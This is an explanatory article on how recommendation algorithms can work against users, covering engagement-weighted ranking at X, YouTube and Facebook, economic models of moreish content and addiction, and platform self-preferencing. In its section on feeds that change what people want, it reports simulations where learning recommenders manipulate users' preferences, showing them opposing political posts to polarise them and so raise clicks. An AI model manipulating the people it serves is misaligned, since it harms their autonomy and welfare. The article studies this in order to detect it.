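# How recommendation algorithms can work against the people who use them: addictive feeds, self-serving product rankings and the ethics of engagement optimisation

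## How recommendation systems rank items and how their owners earn money

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender systems produce social media feeds, YouTube's suggested videos, Netflix's rows of films and Amazon's product suggestions. These systems exist because the services hold far more items than anyone could look through.

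The company that runs a recommender chooses its ranking objective, the quantity that engineers tune the software to maximise. On most large feeds, that quantity is some measure of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. User welfare is how well off a person is by their own considered judgement. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning and regrets it the next day has increased engagement but not their own welfare. Researchers, courts and legislators have taken an interest in how far engagement and welfare can differ, which depends on how the ranking works and who pays for it.

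### The ranking pipeline

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the general scheme and argued that the big platforms' systems are far more alike than different. Outsiders can follow the details most closely at X, formerly Twitter, because it publishes code for its main feed, "For You". X (2026) described each stage in the documentation for its May release.

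A recommendation system first collects candidates with a fast, rough search, because no platform can practically score every item for every visitor. X gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches everyone else's posts by similarity. For the similarity search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors, posts containing muted keywords and anything the user has already seen.

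Next, a model predicts what the user would do with each remaining post. At X this is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it outputs the probabilities of a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile, a block and a report. The predictions are based mainly on past behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. The predictions are still weak for any single post, but they are effective in aggregate, over millions of users and posts. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

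The system then combines the probabilities into one score per post and sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments. X starts with a few thousand posts and shows 35, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026. When X ranks several posts by one author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The order matters a lot because people rarely reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

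Finally, the user responds, and the response becomes data for the next round. People pay more attention to items at the top, so engineers have to work out how much of a click is due to the item and how much to its position. They also have to show some items whose appeal they cannot yet predict, or the system would never detect new interests. X, for example, can move a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around the fifteenth slot.

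### The scoring formula

The combining step is usually a weighted sum. For a user *u* and an item *i*,

score(*u*, *i*) = Σ [ weight of action *a* × P(*u* takes action *a* on *i*) ]

where the sum runs over every action that the model predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two actions, likes and comments. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B has 5% and 4%. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, so A goes on top. Now let a comment weigh 15. A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, B scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, and B wins easily. The order flips as soon as a comment weighs more than about 1.7 times as much as a like.

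The posts and the user are the same in both rankings. More data can improve the estimated probabilities, but it can't determine how much a comment should count. Somebody at the company decides that, and the decision is a judgement about what the feed is for. X emphasises that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its system, yet the weights are still constants in a configuration file.

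### From star ratings to watch time

Early recommenders used people's stated opinions. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted which posts each reader would rate highly. Netflix did the same with ratings of one to five stars, and in 2006 it offered a million dollars for a better way to predict them. But most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, according to a text by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, republished by Preamble. So designers turned to signals that users provide without being asked. Amazon had already been basing recommendations on purchases since the late 1990s, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's clicks.

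Clicks provide plenty of data, but a click shows only that a title or picture looked promising. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, spread across the site. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time, under which a video nobody opens counts as zero and one abandoned after a minute counts as one minute.

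*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, a 2016 paper by Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes a system of two networks. The first cut millions of videos down to hundreds, and the second ranked those. The engineers trained the second network to predict clicks, but weighted each clicked example by the seconds watched. The odds it learns therefore equal the total seconds watched divided by the number of times users saw a video and did not click. Suppose 1,000 showings lead to 20 clicks and 6,000 seconds of viewing. The learned odds are 6,000 ÷ 980, or about 6.1, which is close to the true average of 6 seconds per showing, so the network in effect predicts watch time.

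Facebook developed the same kind of system in a different way. Around 2010 its engineers set by hand how much a photo should count relative to a text post, then multiplied that weight by measures of how close the user was to the poster and how recent the post was. Machine-learned predictions replaced most of this, and in 2018 the company adopted a weighted sum it called "meaningful social interactions".

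Each change provided more data, or data that was harder to fake, but moved the objective further from what users had said they valued. Watch time shows that a viewer stayed but not whether they were glad they did. Surveys can measure that, so some designers have proposed ranking partly by survey answers.

### What one large feed optimises now

In August 2026 X published more of the code that decides a post's visibility, so that people could, in the company's words as quoted by Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". The release included the weights. Social Media Today relayed the main ones from an analysis by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson:

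| Predicted action | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, not counts of past likes and reports, so many readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a viewer will report a post, the score drops by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would add. The table alone therefore doesn't show which action affects the feed most, because a large weight on something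 people almost never do may move fewer posts than a small weight on something they do constantly.

The code also raises a post's score according to how long the user is expected to view it. By JOPR's reading, each predicted second adds 0.004, so an expected half-minute is worth about as much as a 24% chance of a like. This looks like a change of policy, because an earlier formula that Twitter released in 2023 seemed to contain no prediction of whether a user would pause over a post. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan welcomed that omission, arguing that ranking by such involuntary signals spreads material people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share.

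The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026 that also relies on an AI-assisted reading of the code, Peter Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. The penalty has grown in absolute terms since August but has shrunk slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to 79. The relative change matters for ranking because the order of items in a weighted sum depends on the ratios between the weights.

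Published weights leave much hidden. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called the January 2026 release less transparent than it might first seem. Readers could find preferences written in the code of earlier versions, including one for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. The August release addressed part of that criticism, but the probabilities still come from the model, and X included only a miniature version of it in the May release.

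### What each business model rewards

Laura Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, draws on a review of patents, papers and leaked design documents from five platforms and concludes that business models drive feed designers' choices. Companies earn money from recommenders in four main ways, and large companies often combine them.

Advertisers pay platforms for people's attention. The more time people spend on a platform and the more often they return, the more ads it can show them. Edelson points out that people tend to end intense experiences sooner, whether good or bad, so a platform that maximises viewing time has a reason to recommend milder material. Advertisers' wishes can also alter the order of posts directly. After X has ranked posts, its software can rearrange them so that ads appear only beside those it classes as safe for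 brands.

Subscribers pay the same fee whether they watch for two hours a month or sixty, so the company's income depends on renewals. This weakens the incentive to chase engagement, since an hour that the customer regrets earns nothing extra. But people who stop using a service cancel it, so usage is still a convenient way to forecast renewals. The Partnership on AI argues that engagement serves business goals under any business model, because nobody uses a system that produces none, and notes that engagement dominates recommendation even at the BBC.

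Shops have other incentives. A marketplace that earns a commission on outside sellers' goods gains from showing items that people are likely to buy, especially those with higher prices or commission rates. If it also sells its own brand, it keeps the whole margin on those sales. It can also charge sellers for sponsored positions in the ranking.

Ranking products by likelihood of purchase can produce a different order from ranking them by expected profit, as an invented example shows. A shopper searches for a kettle. An outside seller's kettle costs $40, the shop takes a 10% commission, and the shopper has a 6% chance of buying it, so showing it earns the shop 24 cents on average. The shop's own kettle has a $10 margin and a 4% chance of a sale, so showing it earns 40 cents. The outside kettle would come first if the shop ranked by likelihood of purchase, but ranking by expected profit puts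 the shop's own kettle first. This is a case of self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks or displays its own products more favourably than rivals'. If the outside seller pays 20 cents for each sponsored showing, its kettle earns the shop 44 cents and returns to the top. The seller has then paid for a position that ranking by likelihood of purchase would have given it for free, and may raise its price to recover the cost.

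### Bad proxies and conflicts of interest

A company's interests can therefore diverge from its users' in two ways. First, a feed can hold people's attention for longer than they planned or would choose on reflection, which economists call a self-control problem. Second, a ranking can steer people towards products the company sells or is paid to show, when another product would have suited them better. The first harm shows up in what people say about their own use, but buyers may not notice the second because they never saw the better product.

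Defenders of optimising for engagement can appeal to revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. This is a reasonable starting point, because people mostly click on things that interest them, and a company that overrode their choices would need some other basis for choosing on their behalf. The assumption is weakest when people choose on impulse or when the company has arranged the options.

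Either kind of harm can arise in two ways, and the remedy depends on which is at work. Sometimes the company wants to please its users but optimises a poor measure of their satisfaction. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of online ads showing earwax and toenail fungus. A tiny fraction of people click on them out of morbid curiosity, and the ad systems count those clicks as success but don't record everyone else's disgust. The ads harm the website that carries them as well as its readers.

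Replies on X caused similar trouble. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in an August 2026 post, which appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that spread by making people angry, because an angry reply counted like any other. X responded by raising the weight on replies to friends' posts. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but by JOPR's reading the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier also said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer did not see that drop in their own feed.

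Better measurement can fix a bad proxy, but it does not remove a conflict of interest. Suppose a company could know exactly, and for free, how each recommendation would affect each user's welfare. A company with a bad proxy would switch to the new measure at once. The shop in the kettle example would have little reason to switch as long as its customers kept coming back, because it already knew which kettle the shopper was more likely to want and earned more by showing the other one.

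YouTube adopted watch time as a ranking measure because clicks were a poor proxy for what viewers valued, and the change helped viewers who were tired of clickbait. But a platform funded by advertising earns more when people watch for longer, including when they later regret the time. Even if the company could measure that regret perfectly, it would still have to decide how much revenue to give up to reduce it.

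## Models of how maximising engagement can leave users worse off

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models to work out when engagement fails to measure what people value. No model can establish how often it fails on a real feed, but a good one can show what must be true of people and content for engagement to rise while users' welfare falls, and what data would reveal when this is happening.

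In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform with no conflict of interest, whose owners want only to make users happy. The owners still go wrong, because they see what users do but not how users feel about it afterwards. In the paper's analogy, the platform is a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad, but an empty bowl looks the same in both cases.

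### Two selves and one feed

The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues label them system 1 and system 2, though they don't rely on the psychological theory behind those names. They count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user sees items one after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *p*, the "moreishness" of the content, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
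- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing.
- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

A session has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v̄* − *W*. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each new item happens to appeal to the impulsive self. This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs the user *W*. Adding the two phases gives

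expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In this model, session length represents engagement and utility represents welfare. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, opening it only when the expected utility is not negative.

Raising *p* or *q* lengthens the session, but a higher *p* lowers utility, while a higher *q* raises it if the content is worth more than the alternative. The table gives examples using invented numbers, with *W* set to 1.

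| Content | *p* | *q* | *v̄* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Better content (salad) | 0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 10 | 21 |
| More moreish content (chips) | 0.83 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Drawn-out content | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

Each of the three changes doubles the session from five items to ten. A company that tested them by session length alone would judge them equally good, although the first doubles the user's utility and the other two halve it.

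If the engineers keep making the chips more moreish, *p* eventually reaches 10/11, or about 0.91, where the session is 15 items long and the user's utility is exactly zero. Beyond that point the user stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit, whatever the starting numbers. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, which the researchers suggest could explain why some heavy users abruptly delete their accounts.

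Moreish content can still be good for users, because things that grab people are often more enjoyable too. If the value of an item rises by as much as *p* does, from the same starting point, utility climbs from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, when *p* is 0.55 and the session is about six items long. Utility then falls as sessions lengthen to nearly 20 items, where it is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until sessions reach about six items.

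In this model, maximising engagement can use up all the benefit of a feed, but on average it cannot leave users worse off than they would be without the app. This is because the reflective self foresees the wasted time and stays away when a visit isn't worth it. Real people could end up worse off if they misjudge how long they will stay, or if the content reaches them before they have decided to look for it, for example through a video embedded on another site.

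### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for users in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value. The drawn-out content in the table is an example of the second, where a user watches a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. The user stays for a sound reason, not on impulse, but could have spent the time better.

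They also prove a result in favour of engagement. Suppose that none of the content a platform could choose has a moreishness above some small number α, and that average values all lie within β of a common level *v*₀. Then choosing by engagement costs the user at most

2β*T* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where *T* is the session length under the content that is best for the user. If α is 0.05, β is 0.1, *v*₀ is 3 and *T* is 10, the loss is at most about 2.2, against a utility of around 20. A platform full of salad can therefore maximise engagement and do its users little harm. The trouble is that this defence depends on facts about the content that session lengths alone cannot confirm.

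Other data can help a company tell whether its content is moreish. If surveys after sessions show that satisfaction falls with length beyond some point, then under the model moreishness is at least as high as span. A rush of departures after each reminder to take a break also suggests moreish content, because people who are still interested will carry on, while those scrolling on impulse get a chance to leave. Autoplay removes such chances, so if switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A company can also count visitors, since longer sessions with fewer visitors are a bad sign.

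### Whether users can retrain the feed

Users can respond to a bad feed by skipping what they don't want to see more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) extends the two-selves model to find out how much effort this takes. The reflective self now decides whether to engage with each item, and the impulsive self decides how long the engagement lasts. Users first settle on a strategy, and the algorithm then maximises engagement given that strategy.

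Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a certain singer, whose songs are distracting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this listener plays the singer's songs for ten minutes at a time and calm music for four. An algorithm that maximises listening time will favour the singer unless the listener refuses those songs more than 60% of the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. It also helps the algorithm distinguish this listener from one who wants the singer all day.

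Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm towards what they value only if the weight they give to future recommendations exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, they end up adapting to the algorithm's goal. The threshold can be high, but it falls substantially if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings no benefit in itself. The "not interested" buttons on existing feeds are roughly such signals, if the ranking gives them enough weight. The work is purely theoretical and assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. But it weakens the common defence that people get the feed they have trained, since the people who most need to retrain a feed may be those who find it hardest to think ahead.

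### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 conference paper from Meta's AI research lab, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues use return visits to judge whether users valued their earlier sessions. They reason that a session someone found valuable raises the chance of another visit for some time, whereas one that merely hooked them raises it only briefly. If so, the timing of visits contains information that likes and watch time do not.

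They express this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. A user's rate of visits at a given moment is

rate = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁*s*) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂*s*) ]

where μ is a base rate, the sum runs over all past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. For each past session, α₁ reflects how moreish the content was for this user and α₂ how useful it was. The two β values set how fast each effect fades, and the authors assume that the impulsive effect fades faster. In most of their experiments β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time about 2% of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37% of the reflective one. With enough visits, software can separate the fast decay from the slow one, estimate what the user values and rank items by that alone.

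Agarwal and colleagues prove that the separation is possible if the two effects fade at different rates and the sessions vary enough to expose every dimension of the user's taste. The feed must also stay the same for some interval, and what the user sees must not depend on when they visited before. Real feeds probably violate this last condition. X, for example, filters out posts the user has already seen, so each visit changes what the next one shows.

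The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, generated from the same model that the method assumes. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in their set-up. Ranking by moreishness and utility combined, their stand-in for engagement, achieved only about half as much once the two were even slightly opposed. When both effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of the user's tastes were very poor. In one experiment the software learned from about a million sessions by a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app 20 times a day about 140 years to produce. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would reduce the problem but make the estimates less personal.

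Like other behaviour, return visits can mislead. The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back whatever their experience. Such a habit could fade as slowly as real value does, and the method would then count the habit as value. The paper also warns against just maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do that by making every session moreish enough to bring people back the next day.

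### Rational addiction

Defenders of revealed preference would object to dividing the user into two selves. Their strongest argument comes from the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, whose *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) models even an addict as one person with consistent aims.

In their theory, a person has a stock of habit that grows with consumption and decays with abstinence. A larger stock can make the person worse off overall while making the next dose more rewarding. In simplified form, the person chooses consumption *c* in each period to maximise the discounted sum of *u*(*c*, *S*), where *S* is the stock, the next period's stock is (1 − δ)*S* + *c*, and δ is the rate of decay. The person understands all of this and plans accordingly. Someone can start, use more and more and be unhappy, and still be making the best choice available, given their circumstances and how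 much they care about the future.

The theory implies that a person who scrolls a feed for three hours a night has already weighed the lost sleep and the strengthening habit against the pleasure, so a company that cut the session short would make them worse off by their own standards. The theory can also explain why some people quit overnight, since Becker and Murphy argued that strong addictions end abruptly if they end at all. The sudden departures that Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to moreishness are therefore not evidence for one theory over the other.

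Plans and commitments are better evidence. A consistent planner would not regularly scroll for longer than planned, and would have no reason to pay for a lock on their own phone, because they could just stop. Setting time limits, or deleting an app and reinstalling it a few days later, is easier to explain if people's preferences conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that found self-control problems of this kind on social media. They also propose a test that a platform could run on its own data. If more users switch on break reminders as engagement rises, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off.

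The two theories are partly compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness covers only part of addiction, because their model leaves out how past use changes later enjoyment. A real user could have a growing habit and fail to account for it.

The two-selves reply also has a weakness, since it rests on an assumption about whose preferences count. Someone might resolve every January to watch less television and then enjoy watching it all year, and it isn't obvious that the January self is wiser. That is a value judgement, which a mathematical model can't settle. Siding with the reflective self can still respect people's choices, because setting a time limit is as much a choice as watching another video. A ranking objective built from clicks and watch time counts the extra video but not the time limit.

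### Feeds that change what people want

In Becker and Murphy's model, the addict foresees how consuming something now will change their later tastes. With a recommender, the software's results may improve when users' tastes change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a system judged by how well it predicts clicks can score better in two ways. It can make better predictions, or it can end up with users who are easier to predict, either because their interests have changed or because the unpredictable ones have left.

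Krueger and colleagues built a simple simulated news site. Showing users a type of article always increased their interest in it, and people visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top story. The researchers wrote these effects into the simulation, so it provides no evidence that real readers respond this way. They tested whether the training method would make the shift larger. They first trained a small neural network in the ordinary way, then added an outer loop in which 20 networks trained side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replaced the worst fifth. Accuracy improved, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site.

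The outer loop kept the networks that scored well, and some of them scored well because their users had become predictable, even though no network had planned to change anyone. Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a ranking and keep the one with the best results, although the simulation can't show that such tests have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the networks among separate groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This remedy worked in simpler tests but not on the news site.

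The concern is more direct with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say "user tampering" occurs when a system recommends something different from what it would recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 posts from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They assumed that whenever users saw posts from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own. They based this rule on studies of polarisation on social media, but simplified it heavily.

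The algorithm learned a strategy with three stages. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the user clicked more often than before. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrist users mostly centrist posts, because it could not shift their preferences in a way that increased engagement.

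A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that the user first sees eight right-wing posts, and that these raise the chance of clicking a left-wing post to 60%, a figure invented for illustration. The eight posts would then produce 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 would produce 13.2, for a total of 14.

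In the actual simulation, tampering had only a small advantage. A crude alternative that recommended posts at random ten times and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned about as many clicks. The algorithm still settled on tampering every time it was retrained, so a company could not count on training to produce a harmless strategy just because one performs nearly as well.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to detect such effects before a system goes live. They train a model on past recommendations and choices, then use it to forecast how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compare the forecast with preferences they treat as safe, such as those people would develop if they saw random items. Suppose the new feed would lead someone to value political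 videos at 0.9 each, while a random feed would lead them to value the videos at 0.3. Each political video they choose would then add the difference, 0.6, to a score measuring the shift in their preferences. A high score is a reason to investigate.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a rule from earlier research. The forecasts were almost as good as those made using the rule itself. The reinforcement learner drove users' preferences towards a single point, and so did a short-sighted recommender, though to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure, the reinforcement learner scored 35% worse than the short-sighted system, which scored 40% worse than a version penalised for shifting preferences. But the measure does not distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones, such as discovering a love of astronomy through a good recommendation,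 and the researchers accept that their approach will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

Preference change is a problem for revealed preference even when people have no trouble with self-control. A person whose tastes a feed has changed may plan to click, enjoy it and regret nothing. Their choices show what they want now, but not whether they would have agreed to the change. Ordinary engagement statistics can't detect this, because a system that completely changed someone's tastes would still look successful as long as the person kept engaging.

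It is uncertain how much of this happens on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also noted that YouTube and Meta were among the companies leading work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and that this work had significantly improved real-world performance. X's published code, by contrast, scores each post mainly by the immediate reactions it is likely to get. That leaves less room for sacrificing clicks now to gain more later, but in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues even a short-sighted recommender changed its users' tastes.

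## Models of when a platform steers customers to what it profits from

In the models so far, one click is much like another, but a shop, search engine or comparison site earns more from some sales than from others. Economists analyse such a platform as an adviser paid by one side, like a financial adviser who earns a commission on some of the funds they recommend. Such an adviser will usually favour the options that earn them more, but this does not always leave customers worse off.

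### A ranking rule that counts the margin

A simple rule captures the tilt:

score = match value + λ × margin

Match value is what the product is worth to this customer minus its price. Margin is what the platform earns from the sale. λ (lambda) is how much match value the platform will give up for one more unit of margin.

In an invented example, a rival's product has a match value of 10 and earns the platform a margin of 1, while the platform's own product has a match value of 7 and a margin of 4. The rival's product ranks first by 10 to 7 if λ, the weight on margin, is 0, and by 10.5 to 9 if λ is 0.5. At λ = 1 both score 11, and above that the platform's own product ranks first. A customer who buys it gets 3 less in match value than from the rival's.

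The order flips when λ exceeds the gap in match value divided by the gap in margin, which here is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. A small λ therefore changes the order only of products with similar match values. If the platform's own product had a match value of 9.7, it would rank first once λ passed 0.1, and the customer would lose 0.3 in match value.

Payments for sponsored placements count towards the margin. A shop that gives its own brand the top spot gives up what a rival would have paid for that spot, so selling advertisements makes self-preferencing more expensive.

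Subscription services can have a λ too, although they have less reason to chase viewing hours. Gambato and Sandrini (2023) model a streaming platform that pays royalties according to what subscribers watch, so each viewing costs it money. Suppose one film has a match value of 10 and a royalty of 4, and another has a match value of 8 and a royalty of 1. The platform ranks the cheaper film first once λ exceeds two-thirds. In Gambato and Sandrini's model, the platform has no reason to bias its recommendations when all content is equally good. When quality differs, it always favours the cheapest content, which hurts subscribers and the producer of the better content.

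### Sending shoppers the long way round

A platform that served each customer only once might as well rank by profit alone, but most platforms want people to come back. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models that trade-off. Its examples include supermarkets that put milk and bread at the back so that shoppers walk past everything else.

In the model, an intermediary directs people to two stores. Each person likes one store better but doesn't know which, and every visit takes some effort. The intermediary knows each person's favourite and chooses how often to send people there first. It earns money whenever someone visits either store.

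In an invented example, 1,000 people would each get $8 of value from their favourite store and $2 from the other, and their costs per store visit are spread evenly from $0 to $10. With accurate directions, the 800 people with costs below $8 visit at least one store. The 200 with costs below $2 visit both, and the other 600 stop at their favourite. Random directions send half of those who would have stopped at one store to the wrong one first. This makes a trip worth less, so only the 600 people with costs below $6 come.

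Whether the lost traffic matters depends on how much each store pays the intermediary. If the favourite store pays $1 per visit and the other pays $3, the intermediary earns $1,400 from accurate directions and $1,800 from random ones. If the other store pays only 50 cents, it earns $900 from accurate directions and $800 from random ones. The intermediary is therefore most tempted to divert people when the things they came for bring in little money and the things they pass on the way bring in a lot. Hagiu and Jullien give the example of fashion magazines, which earn almost nothing from their articles and make them hard to find among the advertisements.

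Diversion in this model harms people by wasting their trips and keeping some of them away, though everyone who visits still gets what they wanted. Hagiu and Jullien also describe how diversion can help shoppers. It sends each store more visitors who are only mildly interested in its goods, and the store may cut its prices to win them over.

Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, found that platforms that charge customers for access have weaker incentives to divert search than platforms that don't, because they earn more from each customer they attract.

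### Why bias can improve the favoured product

Sellers also respond to bias. A seller who can count on being recommended may raise its price or invest in a better product. De Cornière and Taylor's *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019) sets out when each happens.

In de Cornière and Taylor's model, two sellers offer different styles of product, and customers' tastes are spread evenly between them. Some customers compare the offers themselves. The others rely on an intermediary that owns one of the sellers and sends it some customers who would have been slightly better off with the rival. The outcome depends on how sellers raise their earnings per customer. Sellers' and customers' interests are "conflicting" if sellers earn more at the customer's expense, as when they compete on price, and "congruent" if earnings and customer benefit rise together. A free website fits the congruent case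 if advertisers pay more to appear beside better content.

When interests conflict, bias always hurts customers as a group. Suppose neither seller has production costs, a customer with the most one-sided taste would lose $10 of value by choosing the wrong seller, and 60% of customers rely on the intermediary. Without bias, both sellers charge $10. If the intermediary misdirects a quarter of the customers who rely on it, the model's formulas give a price of $11 at the favoured seller and $9 at the rival, which cuts its price to attract customers. Customers who trust the advice lose about 53 cents each on average, from higher prices and poorer matches. Those who compare for themselves gain 10 cents, because most of them buy from the cheaper rival.

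The result can reverse when interests are congruent. A free map service that a search engine favours has more users, so each improvement brings in more advertising revenue and the service invests more, while its rival loses users and invests less. Customers gain overall if a poor match does them little harm and quality is cheap to improve. Otherwise the harm from poor matches outweighs the improvement.

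The distinction also affects remedies. When sellers compete on price, customers benefit from a duty to give less biased advice, and from forcing the intermediary to separate from its own seller. Separation hurts customers when interests are congruent, because the intermediary can then charge the recommended seller for its position, which leaves that seller less reason to invest. Requiring the intermediary to recommend each seller half the time fails in both cases, because each seller would be sure of half the customers who follow the advice and would compete only for those who don't.

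### The efficiency defence of own brands

Kittaka, Sato and Zennyo (2023) point out in *Self-Preferencing by Platforms*, a survey of this literature, that de Cornière and Taylor's model leaves out commissions. Unlike the intermediary in that model, a marketplace such as Amazon takes a commission from the rivals it competes with, so it loses that commission when it steers a shopper away from an outside seller. The main defence of own-brand promotion starts from this loss.

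Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, argues that the conditions for harm are rarely met. When outside sellers compete hard with one another, he writes, a marketplace gains from recommending its own version only if that makes customers better off. Suppose competing sellers can supply a kettle for $30, and shoppers will pay up to $36. The marketplace charges sellers a $6 fee, so the kettle sells for $36. If the marketplace's own identical kettle cost $33 to supply, it would earn only $3 by selling that one instead. It gains from promoting its own kettle only if it can supply the kettle for less than $30 or make a better one.

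The argument depends on how large a fee the marketplace can charge. Suppose it can charge only $2, perhaps because it applies one commission rate to many kinds of goods. Competition then brings the price of the outside kettle down to $32. If shoppers buy whatever appears first, the marketplace can list its own kettle first at $36 and earn $3 on each sale instead of $2, while each shopper pays $4 more.

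Own brands are also often cheap, which may justify a high ranking. In a sample of 14,610 products, Dendorfer and Seibel (2025) found in *What's In the Box?* that Amazon Basics items cost about 30% less on average than other brands' products and had slightly higher ratings. In the ranking rule, a lower price raises the match value, so an own brand can come first even when λ is 0. An own brand at the top of a page is therefore not by itself evidence of bias, although the averages don't show whether a particular product belongs there, since the goods may differ in quality.

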